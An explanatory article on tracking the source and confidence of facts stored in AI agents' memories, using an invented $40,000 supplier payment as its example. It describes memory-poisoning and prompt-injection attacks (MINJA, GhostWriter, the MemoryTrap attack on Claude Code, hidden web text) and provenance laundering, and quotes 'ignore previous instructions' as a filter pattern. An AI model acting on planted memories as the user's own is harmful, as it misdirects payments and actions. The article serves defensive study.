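# Source and Confidence Records in AI Agent Memory, and Limits on Irreversible Actions

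## How a remembered fact comes to drive an action

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model operates tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system, on behalf of a user. A language model on its own retains nothing between sessions, so developers increasingly give agents a memory, which is a store outside the model where the agent saves facts and notes and can recall them days or months later. Microsoft (2026) lists communication style, details of past projects, key contacts and standing instructions among the things that current assistants save. Each stored item is a memory record, and its provenance is the account of where it came from and what happened to it afterwards. An agent can lose a record's provenance or never write it down, which matters most when a recalled fact leads to an irreversible action.

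### From observation to payment

In an invented example, a company uses an assistant for its purchasing paperwork. In March the assistant comes across bank details for a supplier, Harlow Components, and saves them. In May an employee asks it to pay Harlow's invoice for $40,000. The assistant searches its memory, finds an account number and prepares a transfer.

Seven steps lead from the agent first seeing the account number to the money moving, and the first four happen in March. First the agent observes, taking in text from the user, a tool, an email or a web page. Then it writes, picking out whatever looks worth keeping. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many practical agents do not keep the raw text. Instead, a language model rewrites it into something shorter, a step called consolidation, so a two-page letter about payment terms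 may become one sentence. The agent then stores that sentence with its other records.

The remaining three steps happen in May. First, software retrieves the few stored records that most resemble the new request and adds them to the model's prompt alongside the employee's words. The agents that Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* retrieved three to five records per request. Next, the model proposes an action, here a call to the payment tool with an account number and an amount. Finally, the surrounding software executes the call unless a check outside the model, known as a gate, blocks or holds it.

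Xu and colleagues express the same chain in notation. Consolidation is a function *C* that turns the observations *O* from the first task into a set of memories, *M* = *C*(*O*). In the second task, the retriever returns a subset *R* of *M*, and the model proposes an action *a* = (tool, arguments, *ρ*), where *ρ* labels the call's consequences outside the system. The model plans the payment from *R*, without access to *O*.

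So in May the assistant's context contains the sentence "Harlow Components takes payment to the account ending 4417." An employee may have dictated those details, the company's accounting system may have returned them in answer to a query, or the assistant may have read them on a web page while looking up Harlow's address. The sentence is identical in all three cases, so unless the memory store records the source separately, neither the model nor the payment software can distinguish them. Consolidation can make matters worse by rephrasing a web page's claim as the user's own habit, which Xu and colleagues call provenance laundering.

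### Truth, source and authority

The remembered account number raises three easily confused questions: whether it is correct, where it came from, and whether the agent may rely on it to send $40,000. Answering one does not settle the others.

If the number came from a web page and is right, the payment would reach Harlow, but the company would have relied on whoever wrote the page, and another page might give a different number. If an employee dictated the number and transposed two digits, the number is wrong even though it came from a source the company has every reason to trust. A number from the accounting system may have been right when the assistant saved it but wrong since April, when Harlow changed banks.

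The third question is how much authority a memory has, meaning how consequential an action it may justify. The answer depends on the action as much as on the memory. A number from a web page is good enough to fill in a draft payment that an employee will check against the invoice, but not to release the money. Xu and colleagues base their proposal on this distinction between a memory's usefulness and its authority. In their scheme, a memory derived from outside content can stay in the store and inform the agent's work, but it cannot by itself authorize a purchase, a change of credentials or a destructive operation.

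Idan Habler, a security researcher at the network company Cisco, argues in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that companies often mistake the permanence of AI memory for accuracy. If a rule has been stored for a year, that shows only that nobody has removed it. The rule may be out of date, or someone may have planted it.

### Actions that cannot be undone

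An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without significant effort or loss, or if nobody can undo them at all. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Saving a draft email is easy to reverse. A user can restore a file from the recycle bin until someone empties it. The sender of an email can't take it back and can only follow it with a correction. Deleting the only copy of a customer database is much worse. A wire transfer is also very hard to reverse, because the sending bank can ask for the money back, but the request may well fail if the recipient has already moved it.

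Xu and colleagues use a related scheme that sorts actions by their consequences outside the system. Their five classes are reading, navigation, side effects, purchases or payments, and changes to credentials or secrets. This ordering only roughly tracks reversibility. A shop may refund a purchase, but nobody can undo the disclosure once the wrong recipient has read a confidential email. The two orderings agree on the $40,000 invoice, since a transfer to a stranger's account is a payment and is very hard to reverse.

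### Honest error and memory poisoning

An account number in the store can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. The assistant may misread a digit on a scanned invoice, the consolidating model may merge two suppliers with similar names, or a correct number may become outdated.

The other way in is memory poisoning, in which someone plants false content for the agent to recall later. Microsoft describes three routes: a link that opens an assistant with a prefilled request, hidden instructions in a document, email or web page that the assistant processes, and text that a user is tricked into pasting. Memory poisoning is related to prompt injection, in which a model follows outside text as if it were an instruction, but its effect can last longer. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia explains in O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that an injected prompt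 typically loses its effect when the conversation ends, whereas the agent may recall a planted fact and act on it weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains invisible text naming a firm as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a fact about how the organization handles travel. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the firm. The invoice case would work the same way if the invisible text had given a bank account for Harlow Components.

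The delay also makes poisoning hard to test for. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, in Homeland Security Newswire, describes 2,614 simulated attack sequences that its writer studied with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. In the study, some attacks looked like normal behaviour through much of an interaction, and evaluations that examined one step at a time could miss them until the effects appeared.

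When an agent makes a payment, an honest error and a planted falsehood in its memory look alike, since each is a plausible sentence with a wrong account number. A mistyped number often belongs to nobody, so the bank may reject the transfer. But an attacker plants the number of an account he controls, so the bank doesn't have that reason to reject it.

### How well poisoning works in experiments

The best-known measurements come from Dong and colleagues, who named their attack MINJA (Memory INJection Attack). MINJA needs only an ordinary user account, whereas earlier researchers had assumed an attacker who could edit the memory store directly. The attacker sends requests that lead the agent itself to write misleading records, for instance that one patient's data are now filed under another patient's number. When a second user later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records,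 follows their reasoning and opens the wrong patient's file.

Dong and colleagues tested this on three kinds of agent, built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which handled health records, online shopping and general questions. On average, 98.2% of the injection attempts produced the intended malicious record. The attack success rate averaged 76.8%, ranging from 57.0% on one set of hospital data to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o. Dong and colleagues counted a test request as a success when the agent's response contained the planted reasoning, whereas the attack success rate is commonly the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the unauthorized action. Press accounts have since attributed similar figures to the wrong models. TechRadar names GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which belong to a later re-examination.

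Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did that re-examination in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* and argued that MINJA's conditions were idealized. They attacked a health-record agent once with an empty memory and once with six legitimate records already in it, two of them about the targeted patient.

| Condition | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
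|---|---|---|
| Empty memory, 3 records retrieved | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six legitimate records, 3 retrieved | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records, 10 retrieved | 38% | 27.27% |

That is a large drop for only six records. With Llama, the planted material was still injected almost every time (99.95% by the paper's measure), but it did not change the answers, which suggests that correct examples about the same patient outweighed it. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three and the attacker sent four preparatory requests instead of two, much of the attack's effect returned. The number of retrieved records seems to be the cause, since the extra requests alone made no significant difference.

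This doesn't necessarily refute Dong and colleagues' findings, because the tests differed. Sunil and colleagues used a single pair of patients, small models and a retrieval method that counts differing characters, whereas Dong and colleagues compared texts by meaning. Sunil and colleagues' attacker also made only two to four preparatory requests, compared with fifteen for each pair in the original health-record tests. When Dong and colleagues tested dilution themselves by raising the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset but stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and on the shopping task. The two papers suggest that legitimate records protect an agent when they concern the same subject and resemble the coming request closely enough to be retrieved instead of the planted ones. If this also holds for payments, a supplier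 the company has paid twenty times is harder to impersonate than one it is about to pay for the first time.

MINJA is also limited by its assumption that all users share one memory. A purchasing department's assistant might work that way, but a fraudster outside the company would first need to take over an employee's account. The more natural route for an outsider is content that the agent reads while working. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) finds this route neglected, and criticizes one earlier attack through web pages because it worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. A newer attack, GhostWriter, uses hidden prompts and outside content. According to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*, GhostWriter's developers at New Mexico State University planted memories in roughly 98% of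 attempts, and the agents later acted on them around 60% of the time.

Saving and recalling less would reduce agents' exposure to memory poisoning, but it would also make them less effective. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that the generous writing and retrieval policies that help agents with long tasks also create more opportunities for poisoning.

### Attacks outside research

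As of early November 2026, attackers had not taken up memory poisoning on any broad scale, and most known cases were demonstrations by researchers, according to Kasabji in O'Flaherty's article. The clearest exception is its use by companies to promote themselves. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that tried to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. The companies, all real businesses, hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links, and ready-made software for building such buttons was freely available. Microsoft counted attempts and gives no success rate, but notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

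The attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the clearest demonstration of what can happen when a memory has no source label. The version Cisco examined loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape everything the model does, and the model treated those lines as the user's own. Cisco's researchers built a software package that, once the user approved its installation, overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. The agent then recommended storing secret keys in shared source code, without any warning. Habler, who worked on the research, calls the method MemoryTrap in his interview with Help Net Security.

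Anthropic changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that user memories no longer enter the system prompt. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and any script running as that user, and that users must vet the software they install. This position has some merit, because an attacker who can already run code on a computer has many other ways to do harm. MemoryTrap is therefore weak evidence about how easily an outsider gets in, but much better evidence about how far an agent will follow a planted sentence that it mistakes for the user's.

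Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports a related incident from October 2026, which was a real case, not a demonstration. The firm Forever Security found an instruction file planted on a customer's computer. The file told OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a malicious package, which Forever's software stopped. The agent reads such a file when it starts work in a folder, so no false memory was involved. But it faced the same difficulty as the assistant with Harlow's account number, because the text looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and nobody could establish how it had got there.

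## What a memory record must say about its source

A memory store should record as much about a fact's source as the company will need for later decisions. The company needs less information to trace an error than to let an assistant send $40,000 to an account stored in its memory.

Three designs from 2026 differ on what belongs in the record. Xu and colleagues built and tested the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), software that sits between an agent and its memory. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers on agent security and sketches a digitally signed memory entry, which it describes as illustrative and not ready for deployment. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposes a common format for agent memories. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit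 to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It is not a standard and expires in January 2027.

### Source class, author and time observed

The source class is the kind of channel a fact came through, such as the user, a trusted tool, the agent's own notes or outside content. It lets software limit how a memory is used without interpreting its text. If the Harlow record lacks a source class, the company has to treat all remembered account numbers alike. Trusting them all as if an employee had dictated them would let text from a web page determine where a payment goes, while treating them all as web content would hold up ordinary invoices.

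As well as the class, the record needs the author's name and some reason to believe it, because an email from Harlow's accounts department and one from a fraudster using Harlow's name are both outside content. The name at the bottom of an email is no help, because the sender can type any name. A staff login or an authenticated connection to the accounting system is much better evidence.

Infantado and Leroux require each record to name an "actor", the person or program that wrote it, and allow it to name whoever the actor was working for. If the assistant saved Harlow's number at an employee's request, the record can name both. A separate source reference records where the number came from. Proof of the actor's identity is optional, but without it, a company that discovers one wrong account number can't easily find the others that came from the same person or stolen login.

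The time of observation matters for facts that change. If Harlow moved to a new bank in April, an account number that the assistant saw in March needs checking, and one that it saw in May probably doesn't. The time also helps the company find records that may be false. If Harlow reports that someone altered its website between 10 and 14 March, the company can pick out the records that came from the site on those days, but only if the records are dated.

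A forged page can carry any date its writer likes, so it matters whose clock supplied the time. Infantado and Leroux treat times from a source or a client program as untrusted until someone validates them, and allow a record to omit them. They require the record to include the time the memory service stored it, which is the latest the assistant could have seen the number.

### Links to the originals

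A link to the original lets an employee reopen the page or message a remembered fact came from. Without the link, an employee who doubts the account number ending in 4417 can only look for another number to compare it with.

Storing one source identifier with each fact is not enough, as Zep (2026), a company that makes memory software for agents, explains. In ordinary data processing, software copies a value from one place to another by fixed rules, so a pointer to the first place fully describes the value's origin. But a language model that extracts facts may read several sources at once and write a sentence that matches none of them word for word, which a single pointer can't represent. A single pointer also can't represent later changes, such as when the software decides that "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are one person and merges their entries, or when new information replaces the old.

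Harlow's record could easily have this problem. The model might have taken the name "Harlow Components" from the accounting system and the account number from a web page, then combined them into one sentence. If the record can hold only one source identifier and the software keeps the accounting system's, the account number will also appear to have come from the accounting system.

Zep keeps each chat message, piece of a document or data record exactly as it arrived and calls it an episode. Every derived fact has links to episodes. When the software merges two entries, the merged entry keeps the links from both. When a later episode repeats or contradicts a fact, the software adds a link to that episode. For a contradiction, it also records which episode ended the fact's validity and when.

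A link doesn't necessarily indicate support. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record what agents do, separates evidence that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced it. A false memory can cause an agent to make a payment without being evidence for anything. In Harlow's case, one of three linked episodes might be a letter saying that the company no longer uses the account ending 4417. Software that only counted links would wrongly count the letter as corroboration. Links therefore need a type, and Infantado and Leroux suggest labels such as "supports", "contradicts" and "derives from".

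Zep lets the application choose whether a fact counts as verified when "any" of its sources are verified or only when "all" of them are. In its medical examples, a penicillin allergy should block a prescription even if only one source mentions it, because missing a real allergy is worse than heeding a false one. A note that the patient has consented to a procedure should count only if every source behind it is verified, because acting on false consent is worse than overlooking real consent. A supplier's bank details are like the consent note, so one verified source among three shouldn't be enough if the account number came from one of the other two.

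The record also needs to list the transformations that turned the original into the stored sentence. Suppose a web page read "Deposits for export orders go to the account ending 4417" and a model shortened this to "Harlow Components takes payment to the account ending 4417." Without a record that a model wrote it, the second sentence looks like a quotation. With one, an employee has a reason to reopen the original before relying on the wording. PPMF keeps a transformation history for this purpose, and Infantado and Leroux link a rewritten memory to its parent.

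### Confirmation, scope, validity and confidence

A confirmation event records that a particular person approved a particular use of a fact. It doesn't replace the source. If the finance manager approves a number from a web page, the record should show both the page and the approval.

A memory record should include the details of any approval. Suppose an employee clicked "yes" in March when the assistant asked whether to put Harlow's account number in a draft. A record containing only "confirmed: yes" could make that click look like approval for a $40,000 transfer in May. In PPMF, a confirmation raises a memory's authority only for the same person, target, class of action and scope. The scope can include an expiry date or a limit on the amount, though Xu and colleagues' experiments used a simpler version without such limits.

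In general, a memory's scope has to cover whose fact it is and what the fact is for. Infantado and Leroux address only whose fact it is. They assign every memory to exactly one scope, such as a project or an organization, and a link from another scope doesn't by itself give access. Purpose needs a separate field. Harlow, a supplier, might use one account for invoices and another for refundable deposits. If the record omits the purpose, the assistant could send a payment to a genuine Harlow account that is the wrong one for that payment.

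The validity period is the time during which the fact holds. It differs from the retention period, which determines when the store deletes the record. The sample entry from Chen and colleagues expires one year after its creation, a limit meant to stop stale memories from piling up. Under the same rule, Harlow's old account number would stay in the store for eleven months after the change of bank. Zep records when a fact started and stopped being true, separately from when the system received it. The Internet-Draft has optional start and end dates, but passing the end date doesn't change a record's status, so software that prepares payments would have to check the date itself.

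Confidence is a number or grade for how likely the fact is to be correct, and it means little unless the record names who assigned it. Infantado and Leroux store the source's own confidence separately from a reviewer's, with optional fields for the reviewer, the method and the date. The separation matters because a source can claim high confidence without evidence, as a web page can by using the heading "verified bank details". The sample entry from Chen and colleagues gives the grade "high" but no assessor, so a reader can't tell whether it reflects the source's claim, a model's guess or somebody's check.

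### The three designs compared

| Field | PPMF | Signed entry | Internet-Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source class | Source and one of six trust levels | Label such as "user-preference:trusted" | Source reference without a ranking |
| Author or channel | Channel that the platform observed | Session, tool and tool call | Actor, with optional proof of identity |
| Time observed | None | Creation time only | Optional, but storage time required |
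| Links to originals | Source field | Reference to the tool call | Evidence references |
| Transformations | History | Step in the agent's plan | Parent version and activity |
| Confirmation | Event for one person, target, class of action and scope | Policy that allowed the write | Review status |
| Scope | Part of the confirmation | Whether other sessions may use the entry | Required |
| Validity | Possible expiry of the confirmation | Deletion date | Optional start and end |
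| Confidence | None | Grade without an assessor | Optional grades with optional assessor |

PPMF is the most useful of the three for deciding on actions and the least useful for dates. The Internet-Draft is nearly the reverse. Its review status can be "corroborated", meaning that supporting evidence or an authorized check exists, but Infantado and Leroux warn that this doesn't guarantee the record is true. The status also doesn't determine whether the assistant may send money. The designs don't conflict, and a company could add PPMF's trust levels to the Internet-Draft's format.

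Xu and colleagues write their six-part record as *m* = (*c*, *s*, *τ*, *h*, *r*, *e*), where *c* is the content, *s* its source, *τ* a trust level, *h* the transformation history, *r* the risk labels and *e* a flag for anything derived from outside content. The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are UNKNOWN, EXTERNAL, TRUSTEDTOOL, USERHISTORY, USER_CONFIRMED and SYSTEM. Harlow's number would be EXTERNAL if it came from a web page, TRUSTEDTOOL if it came from the accounting system, and USERHISTORY if an employee typed it in an earlier session. PPMF requires USER_CONFIRMED for a payment, and the number would reach that level once an employee approved it through the platform's own interface.

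The levels rank sources by authority. An employee is entitled to give the assistant instructions and the accounting software isn't, so bank details that an employee typed from memory outrank those from the accounting system, even though the accounting system is more likely to be right. This does little harm to payments, because neither level is enough to approve one.

When a memory draws on several sources, each claim in it gets at most the level of the weakest source behind that claim. For a claim *q* in a memory *m*, Xu and colleagues write this as

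auth(*q*, *m*) ≤ min { auth(*o*) : *o* ∈ supp(*q*) },

where supp(*q*) is the set of observations that support the claim. The only exception is a recorded confirmation. Because the rule applies to claims and not to whole sentences, Harlow's name can keep the level of the accounting system while the account number stays EXTERNAL. A similar rule covers tools. If a trusted tool reads a web page, its output counts as EXTERNAL, because the tool's login shows which program answered and nothing about where its data came from.

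Taken literally, the rule lowers a claim's authority when a less trusted source agrees with it. If the accounting system and a web page agree on Harlow's number, the claim drops to EXTERNAL, below the level it would have from the accounting system alone. Anyone could therefore lower the number's authority by publishing it. This errs on the side of refusing, and a confirmation would fix it, but the rule can't count agreement between sources in a claim's favor. Doing that would require a separate link for each source, as in Zep's design.

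### Who fills in the authority fields

In PPMF, the language model that writes a memory supplies only its content. The platform, meaning the ordinary software around the model, fills in everything that affects authority. It takes the source from the channel the text arrived through, confirmations from user interface events, and risk labels from tool definitions.

The model that writes a memory's content must not also control its trust field, because it reads the outsider's text while writing. A web page can include the words "user-confirmed", and the model might copy that claim into the trust field. In PPMF, the words may still end up in the content, but the gate never reads it.

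Xu and colleagues compared this with a method called Self-Ask, which infers a memory's origin from its wording. They used 726 scenarios built from recorded agent runs, with 20 decoy memories in each. A permissive version of Self-Ask let through 98.4% of the unauthorized actions. A strict version stopped them all but refused every legitimate action. PPMF, which used the platform's records, stopped all the unauthorized actions and allowed 99.0% of the legitimate ones. These results depend on the platform's records being correct, which the experimenters could ensure but a company can't. When the experimenters forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of the attacks succeeded.

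The platform also can't detect everything that happened before the text reached it. Harlow's number is in the accounting system because Harlow supplied it, perhaps in a letter that a clerk copied. If the company traced every number to its origin, nearly all suppliers' bank details would count as outside content. The company has to choose where to stop tracing, and it should give the accounting system a higher level only if someone checks bank details before entering them.

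### What a signature proves

A digital signature can protect a record after the platform has written it. In the design by Chen and colleagues, the memory service computes a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and signs the entry with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the service signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since. This check would expose the kind of direct overwriting that Cisco's researchers used against Claude Code, unless the attacker could also get the service to sign the altered text.

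A valid signature doesn't show that the content is true. If a web page gave a fraudster's account number as Harlow's, the service would sign the fraudster's number. The source label can also be wrong, as the sample entry from Chen and colleagues shows, apparently by accident. The entry records that the user prefers one Python testing tool to another, and its label is "user-preference:trusted". But the agent learned this by reading a project file, and in the accompanying log the result of the same reading is labeled as tool output. The user may well have written the file, but projects also contain files by other people, and the signature would be just as valid if one of them had written it.

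If the signature covers only the sentence in a memory record, someone with access to the store could change the record's source from "outside content" to "user" without invalidating the signature. Infantado and Leroux make signatures optional and prescribe no algorithm, but any signature must identify the material it protects.

### What existing memory systems keep

Many existing systems keep far less than these designs propose. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, compared eleven systems, including their own.

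| System | What remains of the source | What an update does | Whose memory it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Lost on update | Overwrites or deletes | One user |
| Memobase | Nothing, as it deletes the originals | Overwrites | One user |
| Mastra | Nothing after the log's rewriting | Rewrites the log | One agent |
| MemGPT | Raw log | Adds to the log | One agent |
| EmergenceMem | Raw conversation | Adds to the history | One user |
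| Supermemory | Source passage | Adds links that a model infers | One user |
| HippoRAG | Links to passages | Adds without replacing | A document collection |
| Hindsight | Link from fact to source | Keeps the newest version | One user |
| ByteRover | Record for each entry | Logs each operation with a reason | One project |
| Zep | Links to episodes | Marks the old fact as invalid | Multiple sessions |
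| Agent Zero | Origin, time and evidence link | Adds without replacing | An organization |

According to this description, how well the assistant could explain Harlow's number would depend heavily on which product the company had bought. With Memobase, nobody could reopen the message that contained the number. With Mem0, an employee's correction would erase the old number and its history, so the company couldn't later find out which account it had been using in March.

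The comparison comes from a competitor of most of these products, and some entries may be out of date, although Zep describes its own links the same way. The comparison also doesn't cover authenticated authors, confirmation events or signatures. Even Agent Zero's origin field has only five values: scanned, inferred, document, dialogue and manually entered. A signed contract and a saved web page could both be documents, so the field would need something like PPMF's trust levels before software could use it to control payments.

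Protection against tampering seems especially rare. Wang and colleagues examined 71 works on tracing agents' behaviour and found that few reported any way of detecting altered records. They selected the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so they may have missed some. Chen and colleagues found that none of the twelve defences they compared explicitly protects the integrity of stored memory. The twelve don't include the defence by Sunil and colleagues, although it is among the 50 papers Chen and colleagues reviewed, or PPMF, which came out after their search ended.

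### A complete record for the Harlow account

The table below shows two versions of the Harlow record.

| Field | Accounting system, later confirmed | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Harlow Components takes payment to the account ending 4417 | Harlow Components takes payment to the account ending 4417 |
| Exact values | Full account number and payee | Full account number and payee |
| Source class | Trusted tool | Outside content |
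| Author or channel | Accounting system, authenticated connection | Unknown author, web browser |
| Time observed | 12 March, 10:04 | 12 March, 10:04 |
| Link to original | Saved copy of supplier entry | Saved copy of page |
| Transformations | Model's summary of the entry | Model's summary of the page |
| Confirmation | Finance manager, 14 May, for payment to this account up to $40,000 | None |
| Scope | Purchasing department, invoices | Purchasing department, purpose unknown |
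| Validity | Confirmation ends 31 May | Unknown |
| Confidence | High, from finance manager after phoning Harlow | High, from the page itself |

The smallest set of rows that would justify the payment has three parts. The first is the full account number and the payee, stored as separate values that software can compare with the proposed transfer. The second is a link to the saved original. The third is the confirmation event, which records the person, the account, the kind of action, the maximum amount and the end date. The model may extract the account number, because the manager confirms the exact digits, but only the platform should be able to write the link and the confirmation.

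The other fields can be looked up elsewhere or left out. If the platform stores the source class, channel and time with the original, software can find them through the link. The confirmation already contains the purpose and end date. A confidence grade isn't required, because no grade can replace an approval.

PPMF requires even less, because a valid confirmation is enough wherever the number came from. Also requiring a link to the original can help when a fraudster tricks someone into giving a genuine confirmation, a case Xu and colleagues exclude from their guarantee. If a finance manager opens the original and finds a web page instead of the supplier entry she expected, she has a good reason to phone Harlow before approving.

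## How source information is lost when memories are rewritten

A complete record is useful only while it stays attached to the fact it describes. Agents repeatedly rewrite their memories by shortening long observations, merging records on the same subject and turning scattered notes into general rules. They can easily drop words such as "according to a web page", because the sentence reads just as well without them.

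### From a web page to the user's habit

Suppose in March the assistant reads a web page about Harlow's export orders and saves an accurate note. Three small changes turn that note into a claim about how the company works.

| Change | Stored sentence |
|---|---|
| None | A web page says that deposits for Harlow's export orders go to the account ending 4417. |
| Attribution removed | Deposits for Harlow's export orders go to the account ending 4417. |
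| Status promoted | The user sends deposits for Harlow's export orders to the account ending 4417. |
| Scope broadened | The user's usual procedure is to pay Harlow at the account ending 4417. |

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) takes these names from PASB, a study of how agents decide what to consolidate. A model can make all three changes in a single rewrite. Each sentence is a plausible paraphrase of the one above it, but by May the assistant's memory describes payments to this account as routine when nobody at the company has ever made one.

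The survey also distinguishes losing a source from laundering it. If a record has only lost its attribution, its source is unknown, and cautious software can still refuse to make a payment based on it. If laundering makes the record appear to describe the user's own habit, the same software may allow the payment.

Xu and colleagues recorded a case of this loss in a test environment with its own web server. A page contained a hidden note telling the agent to resume "workflow PM-A011" in future related tasks. The model's summary kept the instruction but did not mention that it came from the page. In the next task, the agent followed the instruction and posted a review that the user had not authorized.

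### How often models launder a source

Besides the attack success rate, Xu and colleagues measured a laundering rate, the share of malicious cases in which the stored memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation.

Six open models wrote the memories. Their prompt asked for helpful memories and did not mention tracking sources. The table covers 30 attacks that the researchers invented and 96 they adapted from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle banking, messaging, travel and office tasks.

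| Memory writer | Invented: attack success | Invented: laundering | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.267 | 0.867 | 0.052 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.083 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.567 | 1.000 | 0.104 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 1.000 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.125 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.052 | 0.969 |

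With Qwen2.5-3B on the AgentDojo cases, 8 of the 96 attacks succeeded, but 95 of the 96 memories had been laundered. The store would be full of outside instructions that looked like the user's own, and any of them could still lead to an action later. A tester who counted only unauthorized actions would miss this and might conclude that the agent's memory was fairly safe. In the Qwen2.5-14B row, where the scenarios were the same and only the memory writer changed, attack success rose to 0.490 with nearly the same laundering rate, so the low attack rate with Qwen2.5-3B offers little protection.

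All 96 AgentDojo attacks succeeded when the agent stored the original text. That text still showed where it came from, so software could have checked the source and refused the action. Consolidation made most of these attacks fail at first, but it removed the source information that a later check would need.

The researchers also could not recover the source from the finished summaries. When they filtered the summaries for signs of outside origin, attack success on the invented cases stayed at 0.867 for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.000 for Llama3-8B. A filter for typical attack phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" had no effect on Qwen2.5-14B's memories, because the rewriting had already removed such wording.

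These are small models, far from the strongest available in 2026, and nobody had asked them to keep track of sources. The rates therefore reflect careless memory writing more than the best a model can do. But size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In 1,046 scenarios that Xu and colleagues built from recorded runs of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the attack success rate without a defence was 1.000.

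An agent without a memory feature can also lose a source this way. When a coding agent's session grows too long for the model, the agent compacts it, replacing the earlier conversation with a summary. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) traces planted text through such a summary to real consequences on released agents. A memory system selects what to store, and software can intervene at that point, but a compaction summary has to cover the whole conversation, including whatever the agent read on the web.

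### Three ways to hide an outside source

Summarizing is only one way for outside content to gain a better-looking source. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three.

The first way source information can be lost is through the agent's own summary, as in the Harlow example. The agent becomes the author of the note, and the link to the web page may be gone.

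The second is a trusted tool that repeats outside content. The company's document search may be genuine and authenticated, but if it returns a fraudster's letter, the account number in the letter is still the fraudster's. A record that names only the tool makes the number look like company data.

The third is false agreement among several planted items. An attacker might put the same account number on three web pages and in an email. Software that counts matching records would find four sources for the number, even though the attacker wrote all four.

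### What Louck proved

Louck calls a check malleable if an attacker can use these methods to raise a memory's authority without anyone trustworthy approving it. Let *D*(*x*) be the authority that a check *D* gives to a memory *x*, and let *τ* be any sequence of laundering steps. The check is malleable if

*D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*) for some *x* and *τ*.

To find out which checks have this weakness, Louck modeled a simplified agent memory in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system moves from one state to another. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and a record from outside could gain authority only through two independent trusted sources or a new approval from the user. A program examined every state the model could reach.

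In the laundering attack, the agent stores outside content, paraphrases it and acts on it. The program found that a gate fails if it relies on a memory's wording or on links that laundering can alter, because paraphrasing can then change the gate's answer. The gate also fails if the software doesn't fix a record's origin when it first stores the record. The gate was safe in all 3,270 reachable states when it used a fixed origin label that every derived memory inherits.

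Three slots are very few, so Louck extended the argument to larger memories. He had the program check that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one, even from safe states that the system would never reach. He then argued by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference, because new records go only into empty slots, paraphrasing changes wording and links, which don't affect the gate's decisions, and no step can raise a record's authority without the required approval. The argument is reasonable, but no program has verified it for a memory of arbitrary size.

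Like PPMF's results, the proof depends on correct origin labels. The gate must also trace the account number to the record that supplied it. Louck acknowledges that a model could assemble a number from several fragments in its context, which would be hard to trace to any one record.

The theorem applies only to lineage links that a paraphrase can remove or change. If ordinary software records which texts it gave the model before each rewriting, paraphrasing can't alter that record.

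### Rules for rewritten memories

The minimum rule from Xu and colleagues, which limits each claim to the authority of its weakest source, applies to merged memories too.

Suppose that in April the assistant merges three records. The accounting system lists Harlow as an approved supplier, an employee has said to pay Harlow on Fridays, and a web page gives the account number. The merged memory reads: "The usual procedure is to pay Harlow, an approved supplier, on Fridays to the account ending 4417." If the software knows only that all three records went into the sentence, then

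auth(merged memory) ≤ min {TRUSTEDTOOL, USERHISTORY, EXTERNAL} = EXTERNAL.

If the system tracks each claim separately, only the account number drops to that level. Either way, the number can't authorize the transfer. The words "usual procedure" give no further support for it, because the model wrote them.

The rule also holds over repeated rewriting. If a memory *m*₀ becomes *m*₁, then *m*₂ and so on, with no new confirmation, then

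auth(*m*ₖ) ≤ … ≤ auth(*m*₁) ≤ auth(*m*₀).

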